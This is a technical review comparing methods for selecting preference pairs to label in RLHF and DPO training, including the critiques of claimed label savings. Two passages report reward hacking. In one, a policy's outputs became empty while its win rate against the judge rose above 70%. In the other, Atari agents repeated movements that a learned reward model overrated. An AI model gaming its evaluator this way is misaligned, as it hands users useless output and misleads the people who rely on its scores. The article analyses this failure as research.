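Sun and colleagues argue that collectors could get more accurate labels by pairing outputs to different prompts. Suppose the rewards of outputs to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model then choose the better of two random outputs 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises to 72.5% for pairs from different prompts, because their reward gaps are wider on average. They prove that pairing across prompts never lowers accuracy under fairly general conditions, which include a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of rewards for each prompt.

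Labels are most accurate when the answer is obvious, so a more accurate label isn't necessarily more informative. Another result in the same paper supports comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. A given error in a predicted probability causes an error in the reward gap that is about 14 times larger at a gap of 4 than at a gap of 0.

*Reviving The Classics* nevertheless found that pairing across prompts helped all the methods in most cases. The smallest-gap rule improved the most, likely because two outputs to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards may be near copies, while outputs to different prompts rarely are. Pairing across prompts would then give the rule some of the coverage it otherwise lacks.

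A model can make these comparisons easily because it gives every output a number. A person would have to read two prompts instead of one and decide, for example, whether a good explanation of a tax form is better than a mediocre poem. The model's comparisons may not mean much, though. Preference labels determine only differences in reward, so if the golden reward models learned only from pairs that share a prompt, their training labels didn't determine how outputs to different prompts should compare. *Reviving The Classics* acknowledges that comparison across prompts works only if people judge outputs to different prompts on a common scale.

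### Large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* favours pairs with one strong output and one weak one. It builds on the delta learning hypothesis that the quality gap between two outputs matters more for training than the quality of either one.

The pipeline handles 64 prompts per round. Thirty open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each respond to every prompt. Twenty small networks then predict the reward of each response, using features from an existing reward model. The average of their predictions is the reward estimate, and their spread measures model uncertainty. The lower and upper bounds are one or two standard deviations below and above the estimate. The selection rule chooses one pair of responses per prompt, a judge labels it, and the networks retrain on all the labels collected so far.

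Suppose a prompt has four outputs with these predicted rewards:

| Output | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random number between the two bounds of each output and picks the output with the highest number. It then draws a new set of numbers and picks the output with the lowest. If both steps pick the same output, it repeats the second step, and after a set number of failures it picks another output at random. In this example, D's draw is always the lowest and B's is higher than A's a quarter of the time, so DRTS chooses B and D a quarter of the time and A and D otherwise. Because the draws are random, uncertain outputs like B still get labelled occasionally.

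DeltaUCB picks a pair without random draws. For every ordered pair, it subtracts the second output's lower bound from the first output's upper bound, which gives the largest gap the bounds allow. It then picks the pair with the largest such gap. The bounds allow a gap of up to 6 between B and D and up to 5.5 between A and D, so DeltaUCB picks B and D. A rule that picks the smallest estimated gap would have chosen A and B.

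The annotator, the large language model Qwen3-235B, scored each output from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the output with the higher average became the preferred one. The experimenters used DPO to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model that had not yet had any preference training, on the selected pairs. They averaged its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests). They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2.

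With one pair for each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the scores rose by these amounts:

| Selection | Judge's average scores, preferred and rejected | Gain after DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two outputs likely to be best (DTS) | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
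| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One large Qwen model against one small one | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax and DTS are established methods for finding the best of several options by comparing two at a time. Models trained with DPO on pairs chosen by either method did worse than models trained on randomly selected pairs. DTS found excellent outputs, but its rejected outputs were almost as good as its preferred ones. InfoMax mostly chose outputs from small, older models, whose erratic quality was hard to predict.

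### What the one-sixth claim measures

*ActiveUltraFeedback* claims in its abstract to get equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. This claim refers to the average score on the four benchmarks after DPO training. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outscored policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the original UltraFeedback recipe, or by the established methods for finding the best output.

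On the full set of prompts, over half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2 and about a quarter from TruthfulQA. The advantage was 18 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only about 3 on school mathematics and 2 on following instructions. A language model judges AlpacaEval 2, so some of the gain may come from preferences it shares with the Qwen judge.

The claimed saving is much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the whole dataset without active selection, a saving of one-third. Even this saving is uncertain, because over five random seeds DRTS raised the reward model's score by an average of 0.277 and DeltaUCB by 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 gained by random selection in its single run. DeltaUCB's average is much further below its headline result than chance would explain, so the seed test may have used selection settings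 tuned for DPO rather than for reward models. After DPO, the seed averages were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both more than twice the gain from random selection.

The active methods also had an advantage over random selection, which has no settings to tune. For each active method, the experimenters tried up to 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best results after training.

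The last row of the table uses the Olmo 3 method, which assumes that the larger model's output is better and so needs no preference labels. This method gave the largest gain after DPO, mainly because of AlpacaEval 2. A developer who only wants to train a policy with DPO on ordinary prompts could therefore skip all the labeling rather than five-sixths of it. However, the reward model trained on these pairs did badly, so the method doesn't replace labels for every purpose.

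The experiment also can't separate the benefit of adaptive pairing from the benefit of the existing reward model that supplies the features. The label count leaves out the preference data that model was trained on. A collector could pair the outputs that the existing model scores highest and lowest, without updating anything between rounds. None of the nine selection methods compared does this, so it's unclear how much the updating adds.

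Selecting pairs reduces the number of labels needed but requires generating more outputs. With 30 outputs per prompt, 10,000 selected pairs require 300,000 outputs, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. The extra generation is worthwhile if people supply the labels, but less clearly so if a model does.

### Two meanings of "reward gap"

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "gap". Yang and colleagues measure the difference between two outputs according to the policy being trained, while the large-gap rules estimate the difference according to an outside judge.

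*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two measures by subtracting the size of the policy's gap from the size of an outside reward model's gap. The result is large when the reward model scores the two responses very differently and the policy hasn't learned that difference.

Using absolute sizes protects against some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model put a wrong answer ahead by 6.2, while the policy put the right answer ahead by 5.5. Counting the direction of the policy's preference would give a score of 11.7, ranking this mislabelled pair among the most valuable. With absolute sizes, the score is only 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

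Huang and colleagues tested the measure on versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, training each on the top 40% of an existing dataset. The combined measure did better than a large outside gap alone, a small policy gap alone or random selection. But their method needs the reward model's scores for both outputs, and those scores also determine the labels, so it reduces the amount of training data but not the number of labels. To save labels, a collector would have to replace the scores with a prediction that takes little compute.

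*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between gaps from DPO-trained models and gaps from an outside reward model. Its rule gives low priority to any pair with a small gap from either source, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. However, the rule filters pairs that already have labels, and its gaps are positive only when a model agrees with the label. A low or negative gap can therefore mean that the label is wrong, whereas a small gap before labelling can be a reason to ask for a label.

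### Estimating a reward and training a policy

Even with one definition of the gap, the best pair depends on what the label is for. Consider two outputs, and suppose annotators choose the better one with probability $p$, while the model in training currently gives that choice probability $q$. A label for the better output pushes the model towards it by $1-q$, and a label for the worse output pushes it away by $q$. On average, one label therefore moves the model towards the better output by

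$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

If the model starts undecided, with $q = 0.5$, the results are as follows:

| True reward gap | Labels for the better output | Average push towards it | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.018 |

Close pairs are better for measuring the exact size of the gap, because they carry the most information, but clearly separated pairs are better for improving a policy with few labels. At a gap of 0.5, 38 of every 100 labels push the policy the wrong way, and most of the rest only cancel those out. At a gap of 4, almost every label pushes it the right way.

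The formula also shows why the policy's own gap should be small. If the policy already predicts the annotators' choices correctly, $q$ equals $p$ and the average push is zero. The most useful training pairs therefore have a large gap for the annotator and a small one for the policy, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measure.

This calculation treats each pair separately. A reward model also needs varied enough pairs to score outputs that nobody has labelled, which may be why random pairs did much better for reward models than for DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The paper's results for pairs from one large and one small Qwen model also fit the calculation. These pairs have clear gaps but always come from the same two models, and they worked well for DPO but badly for reward models.

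### Training method, candidate pool and evaluator

The choice between DPO and a reward model explains only some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both trained policies with DPO and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, but the large-gap rule did worse than random selection in one study and much better in the other.

The choice of evaluator doesn't explain this reversal either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PairRM both labelled the pairs and judged the resulting policies, which could favour choosing small gaps if that teaches policies PairRM's finer preferences. But policies trained on small-gap pairs also did well when GPT-4 judged them.

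The candidate pools were very different. Yang and colleagues used eight outputs from one policy, so even the most unequal pair may not have contained a truly bad output. The pool in *ActiveUltraFeedback* ranged from some of the weakest available chat models to some of the strongest open ones. When its experimenters limited DRTS to certain models, the average gain after DPO changed sharply:

| Models in the pool | Gain after DPO |
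|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the pool had only the largest models, but about two-thirds remained when it had only the smallest, even though no output came from a leading model. This supports the idea that differences in quality matter more than high quality. The experimenters didn't test random selection on the smaller pools, so it's unknown whether DRTS would still beat it there. The results still suggest that a collector who samples every output from one good policy shouldn't expect a sixfold saving.

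The details of policy training also matter. *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeats the comparison with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. IPO trains the policy to raise its win rate against a fixed policy. SimPO needs no reference policy and scores each output by its average log-probability per token, which reduces the influence of length.

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
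| DPO | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, DRTS's final advantage over random selection shrinks to 0.015, about the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. Random pairs with SimPO also beat DRTS pairs with DPO, so changing the training method helped more than changing the pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best scores with far fewer labels than random selection did, so their advantage would be clearer on a small budget than on a large one. The one-sixth figure depends partly on how badly DPO did with random pairs, though.

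The pool may also explain why the largest-gap rule did poorly in *Reviving The Classics* while DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in the main results of *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The experiments in *Reviving The Classics* drew ten outputs per prompt from a single model. DeltaUCB also accounts for model uncertainty, while the largest-gap rule uses only the estimated gap. No experiment has tested small, moderate and large gaps on the same pools for both reward models and policies.

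### What a simulated annotator leaves out

The quality of PairRM's labels doesn't decline over 20,000 pairs, however similar the two outputs are. People may lose concentration after many hard comparisons, and this would probably affect a small-gap rule most, because it can give an annotator nothing but close comparisons all day.

A single model also has only one set of preferences, so PairRM gives the same answer every time on a pair that would split people 55 to 45. The policy can learn that answer and score well when PairRM judges the results. People's labels would conflict on such pairs, and a collector might need several hundred labels on a single pair to be confident about which output most people prefer. Small gaps may therefore look better in simulation than they are in practice, at least where the outputs are as close for people as they are for the policy. Disagreement should hurt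 large-gap rules less, provided people agree with the model about which outputs are weak, though the Qwen judge agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval.

All three experiments count labels but don't measure how long each would take a person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of cost doesn't account for some pairs being harder to judge than others. A rule that needs one-third fewer labels saves no annotator time if each of its pairs takes 50% longer to judge.

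## Experiments where collection and training alternate

In most of the experiments with models as annotators, the candidate outputs stayed the same during labelling. Developers can also update the policy after each batch of labels, so that the next outputs come from a better policy. Researchers call this online collection. In offline collection, every labelled output comes from the starting policy.

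### Why random pairs improve with the policy

A random pair from an improved policy can be worth many pairs from the old one. Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, and a label is useful only if the pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one. About 2% of random pairs meet this condition, so collecting 100 useful labels takes about 5,050 labels in total. Once the policy is correct 30% of the time, 42% of random pairs are useful and the total falls to about 240, a twentyfold reduction without any selection rule. Most of this gain is lost by the time the policy is correct 95% of the time, when about nine in ten random pairs are useless, mostly because both answers are right.

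Fresh outputs also help correct the reward model. Training pulls the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. If the starting policy rarely produced such outputs, labels collected offline can't reveal the mistake. With online collection, annotators see these outputs in the next batch and can reject them.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) identifies three further decisions that matter when developers alternate collection and training: whether to pool the labels from all rounds, which reward to optimise in later rounds, and which weights the policy starts from in each round. Experiments on pair selection differ on these decisions, so their results are hard to compare directly.

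### An early rule that favours confident pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) alternated collection with DPO training in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* and proposed a selection rule that later studies use as a baseline. In each round, the current policy writes two outputs for each of 2,048 or 4,000 random prompts. The rule selects the 128 pairs with the largest gap between the two outputs' rewards, calculated from the policy itself. GPT-4 labels these pairs, and training restarts from the policy's original weights, using all the labels so far.

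The policies were small: a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, which completed film reviews positively, and a Pythia model with 805 million, which summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over nine runs:

| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
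| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

Muldrew and colleagues report an average improvement in win rate of 1–6%. Based on a rough interpolation between the rows for film reviews, random selection would need about 450 labels to reach the 82% that the rule reached with 256, and about 700 to reach the 87% it reached with 512. The saving in labels therefore fell from about 43% to 27% as the budget grew. On summaries, the rule's advantage grew with the budget, but the standard errors were around one point.

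The rule made no difference in the first batch of 128 labels. Training had not yet changed any output's probability, so every gap was zero and the rule could not rank the pairs.

They argue that large gaps help because a policy learns most when it is confidently wrong, since a surprising label gives a push close to 1. But a label that confirms a confident prediction gives almost none, while an undecided pair always gives 0.5. Confident pairs therefore give a larger average push only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them. The selected batches did contain many confident errors. The gain may also arise because outputs with large gaps tend to differ more in content, so a label on them affects more of the policy's weights.

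Yang and colleagues later found that selecting the pairs with the largest policy gaps did worse than random selection. *CoAct* (2026) uses the rule as a baseline but describes it as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of the original. Results reported under this rule's name may therefore come from opposite choices of pairs.

### Four ways to spend the same labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The labels came from a simulated annotator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It converted its rewards for the two responses in each pair into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled the label from it, so the labels were noisy. The same simulator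 then compared the trained policy's outputs with the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

The prompts arrived in batches of 64. The experiment compared four regimes:

- **Offline:** all outputs come from the starting policy. The reward model trains on the labels, and the policy then trains on the reward model.
- **Periodic:** the latest policy writes the outputs for 400 batches. The reward model and policy then start again from their initial weights and train on all the labels so far.
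- **Online:** the reward model and policy both change a little after every batch. The current policy writes sixteen outputs per prompt, and the simulator compares two of them, picked at random.
- **Information-directed:** training works as in the online regime, but an uncertainty network picks the two outputs.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. In the basic update, if the reward model gives one output a 70% chance of beating another, training pushes the first up by 0.2 and the second down by 0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so a nudge of 0.05 changes the pushes to 0.25 up and 0.15 down.

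### How the uncertainty network picks two of sixteen

An ordinary reward model gives one reward per output and doesn't indicate how well the labels support it. The uncertainty network, which Asghari and colleagues call an epistemic neural network, gives 100 additional versions of the reward. Each version uses two small networks that take the main model's features as input. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained on the labels. Training makes the second network compensate for the first on outputs like those already labelled, so the 100 versions converge there, but their random differences remain on unfamiliar outputs.

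Sixteen outputs form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 versions predicts the chance $p_k$ that the first output wins. The selection rule picks the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

This variance separates model uncertainty from label noise. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_k(1-p_k) + \text{variance of } p_k$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain even if one of the versions were known to be correct, and the second is the disagreement between versions, which more labels should reduce. Some invented pairs show the difference:

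| Pair | Predictions | Label noise | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies, or a pair that splits people evenly | All 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| One output clearly better | All 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
| One output probably better | Half 95%, half 55% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar contrast | Half 90%, half 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

A rule based only on how close the average prediction is to 50% treats the first and last rows the same. The variance rule selects the last row but not the first, so it doesn't favour small or large gaps as such.

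In one of the published examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The method depends on the versions disagreeing where the reward model is likely to be wrong. All 100 use the same features, so if those features don't capture a factual error, all the versions can give the same wrong answer. An ensemble of reward models did not give useful guidance in an experiment on human judgements of summaries.

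### How much of the tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs

With 20,000 labels, the information-directed regime reached a win rate that the offline regime needed more than 200,000 labels to match. The tenfold figure comes from this comparison, so it includes both the labels saved by updating the policy online and those saved by choosing pairs.

The comparison between the online and information-directed regimes isolates the choice of pairs fairly well. Both generate sixteen outputs, update after each batch and use the nudge. They also differ in the final layers of the reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex layers didn't improve the other regimes. However, they report the online results only as a curve and give no label count at which the online regime matches either of the others. The tenfold figure could divide in very different ways:

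| Labels the online regime needs for the same win rate | Saving from updating online | Further saving from choosing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| 50,000 | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 25,000 | 8-fold | 1.25-fold |

Online learning and uncertainty-guided selection both appear to help. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings enormous gains. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, reports that plain online and periodic training help but don't close the gap. The group's 2024 paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared active and passive selection with a fixed policy, so online policy updates couldn't have contributed to its improvement in reward models, which Asghari and colleagues describe as significant. These findings don't establish how much choosing pairs would reduce the number of labels needed.

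The periodic regime can't help to divide the saving at 20,000 labels, because it collects the same kind of data as the offline regime until it gets its first new policy after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels.

Even the saving from updating online is only partly due to fresh outputs. The online regime also trains the policy on the outputs that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the sixteen, and it repeats this on a second batch of prompts that nobody labels. The offline regime trains on random pairs without the nudge, though it keeps the best policy saved during the run. A developer could adopt some of these training changes without collecting labels online.

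### The thousandfold figure

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels would match a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation from fitted curves. They fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where each regime has its own $a$ and $b$. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100% faster. If the two curves have different values of $b$, the ratio of labels needed for the same win rate grows as a power of the budget.

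A modest error in either fitted curve could change the projected saving severalfold. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed curve as for the offline one. If that ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 1.5, about 70-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the largest budget in the experiment.

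Even the measured tenfold figure partly reflects how slowly the offline policy improves with more labels. If its $b$ were 0.1, ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 70% only to about 76%, so a gain of six points at the same budget could be reported as a tenfold saving in labels.

### When an exploring policy asks the wrong questions

Some online methods train the policy to try outputs whose rewards are uncertain but might be high, an approach theorists call optimism. Annotators then compare whatever the policy writes, with no separate rule for picking pairs.

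Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how an optimistic method called VPO can waste labels. Suppose there are three outputs, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. If the first comparison is between the two bad outputs, VPO may keep favouring them because their rewards relative to the good output are still uncertain. It then compares them with each other again, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a unit below the best achievable value for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by $\beta$. When that ratio is 10, this lasts about 11,000 rounds.

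Comparing each new output with one from a fixed older policy avoids this problem, but if the older policy is poor, the new output nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare an output from the current policy with one from the previous round, and prove that the loss no longer grows exponentially. Their proof covers a finite list of outputs without prompts, so it doesn't predict how many labels a language model would need.

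*Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* likewise finds that the number of labels earlier online algorithms need grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The problem is worst when preferences are lopsided, as on questions with an objectively correct answer. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li find that existing exploration bonuses can push the policy towards outputs that are already likely under the reference model, when they are meant to do the opposite.

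### A test in which random selection held up

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection when both used outputs from the current policy. The experiments used online DPO to train four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. Six judges supplied labels in separate runs: the reward models DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. In each run, the judge that labelled the pairs also measured the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy. Seven standard benchmarks tested whether the policy had kept its general abilities.

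The active method combined two of Muldrew and colleagues' criteria. It first selected prompts with high entropy, roughly meaning that the policy's outputs vary a lot, and then selected the pairs with the largest policy gaps. Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based, but its second step favours pairs on which the policy is most certain.

They found no consistent gain in win rate. Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and model in their results, random selection had the higher average in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection won all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. With the full-size GPT-5 as judge, the actively trained policy won only 49% of comparisons with its own starting point, so the labels had brought no visible improvement. Selected results, averaged over three runs, show how much the outcome varied:

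| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
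| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

The last two rows are the main exception. Some of the Gemma-2B runs on harmlessness lost much of their general ability with random selection, but the runs with active selection did not. The average win rate was also higher with active selection, though win rates varied by about 20 points or more between the random runs.

Three runs are too few to establish that active selection prevents such collapses. Benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. On general instructions with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods. With DeBERTa as judge on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost that much only under active selection.

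Win rates can also rise while a policy's outputs become useless. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the average output shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all sixteen sampled outputs were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. A method that looks more efficient by win rate may therefore only have led the policy to exploit a weakness in the judge sooner. This concern could also apply to Asghari and colleagues' comparison, because they used the same simulator to supply the labels and score the policies.

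### The computing cost of selection

Active selection needs fewer labels than random selection but takes more computation. In tests by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of generating outputs, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long.

At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. That is minor if each cycle collects dozens of labels from paid annotators, but if a small reward model supplies the labels, selection can easily cost more than the labels it saves.

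Much of the computation goes into generating outputs that nobody labels. On the summarisation task, Muldrew and colleagues generated 4,096 outputs to choose 128 pairs with their basic rule, or 32 outputs per label. For the version with entropy, they first generated eight outputs for each of 8,192 prompts, which added 512 outputs per label.

The uncertainty network requires much less additional compute. It increases the reward model's parameters by well under 5%, and the online regime with random pairs already generates sixteen outputs per prompt. The need for twenty times the compute therefore comes from one method's design, and a different selection rule may need far less.

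### Why the two experiments disagree

The headline results answer different questions. The tenfold saving is relative to pairs from an old policy, while the test by Oh and colleagues measures what selection adds when the policy is already up to date. If most of the tenfold saving came from updating online, the two results would be nearly compatible. Otherwise, the explanation must lie in how the experiments differ:

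| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Largest disagreement about the winner | High entropy, then largest policy gap |
| Estimate of model uncertainty | 100 versions of the reward | None for the reward |
| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy, through DPO |
| Policy size | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
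| Prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 per task |
| Judge | One simulator with random noise | Six judges in separate runs |

The selection rule is a likely cause. If a policy scores one response in a pair far above the other and the labels support that ranking, all 100 versions of the reward will tend to agree, so the variance rule skips the pair but the large-gap rule selects it. The failure of the large-gap rule is therefore weak evidence against the variance rule. Entropy is not a substitute for the variance, because it measures how varied the outputs are, not whether the policy can rank them by human preference. The entropy calculation also adds up log-probabilities over every token, so it may favour prompts with long answers.

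The training method probably matters too. A reward model lets the policy train on outputs that nobody has labelled, while DPO uses only the labelled pairs. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model and couldn't make it competitive. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than random selection for DPO but slightly better for a reward model. However, the model pool in that paper contained many weak models with erratic outputs, so it differed from both of these experiments.

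Model size is a weaker explanation, because 7 and 9 billion parameters are fairly close. Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models leave little for selection to improve, which could explain why Muldrew and colleagues found a gain with much smaller models. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also had strong pretraining, and selection seems to have helped it. The number of labels could also matter. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, and their rule's advantage on film reviews had already shrunk from six points to two.

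The choice of judge also doesn't settle whether active selection beats random selection. Random selection matched or beat active selection with several different judges, so the negative result doesn't depend on any one judge. The positive result comes from a single simulator whose noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which suits a reward model that assumes the same formula.

An experiment could test the two main explanations for the disagreement, the selection rule and the training method, by using one policy, one set of prompts and one judge. The current policy would generate sixteen outputs for each prompt, and the experimenters would select two using one of three rules: random selection, largest variance or largest policy gap. They would run each rule once with DPO and once with a reward model, training an uncertainty network alongside both. If the variance rule beat random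 selection under both training methods, the selection rule would explain most of the disagreement. If it won only with a reward model, the training method would be the better explanation. The experimenters would also need to report how many labels each version takes to reach the same win rate, as scored by a second judge, and to check general ability.

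## Experiments with labels from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that founded modern RLHF, trained agents to move simulated robots and play Atari games using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. It used adaptive pairing and compared it with random pairing, but that comparison used synthetic labels. Comparisons with human labels came later, and their results are mixed.

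### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The 2017 method trains three reward models, each on its own sample of the labels collected so far. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some labels appear several times in a sample and others not at all. To choose new pairs, the method draws ten times as many candidates as people will label. Each reward model predicts which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and annotators label the pairs whose predictions vary most across the models.

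Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write this rule as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the models that favour the first clip. The formula for Fisher information looks the same, but its $p$ is the probability that an annotator chooses the first clip. If all three models give the first clip a 55% chance, the score is zero because they all favour it, even though the label is close to a coin toss. If they split two to one, the score is 0.22. These are the only possible scores with three models, so in this form the rule can only separate disputed pairs from undisputed ones. When more than a tenth of the candidates are disputed, the choice among them is arbitrary.

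Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the answer, but they left that to future work.

### The comparison with random pairs used synthetic labels

To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues kept the three reward models but picked the pairs at random. They ran this comparison on eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 labels and three runs each. A program with access to the true rewards supplied all the labels and always chose the clip with the higher reward.

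They published a learning curve for each task but did not estimate how many labels the rule saved, and they note that it made performance worse on some tasks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) summarises the result as an improvement on around three quarters of the tasks, which would be about 11 of the 15.

People also labelled pairs for these tasks, but in only one run per task, and always with pairs chosen by disagreement. Without a comparison run using random pairs, the paper can't show whether choosing by disagreement reduced the number of human labels needed.

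The results with synthetic labels may not hold for human labels, because the two had quite different effects. On the robotics tasks, a human label was typically between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On many Atari games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. These differences are as large as many of the savings that researchers claim for adaptive pairing.

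### A return to random pairs

A year later, several of the same researchers went back to random selection. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference labels. They drew clips uniformly at random because selecting by the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random selection and had slowed reward model updates. They give no figures for this comparison, and most of their labels were also synthetic.

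Demonstrations helped more than choosing pairs did. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

They also found a problem with human labels that better-chosen pairs might not solve. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic labels. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward those movements, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

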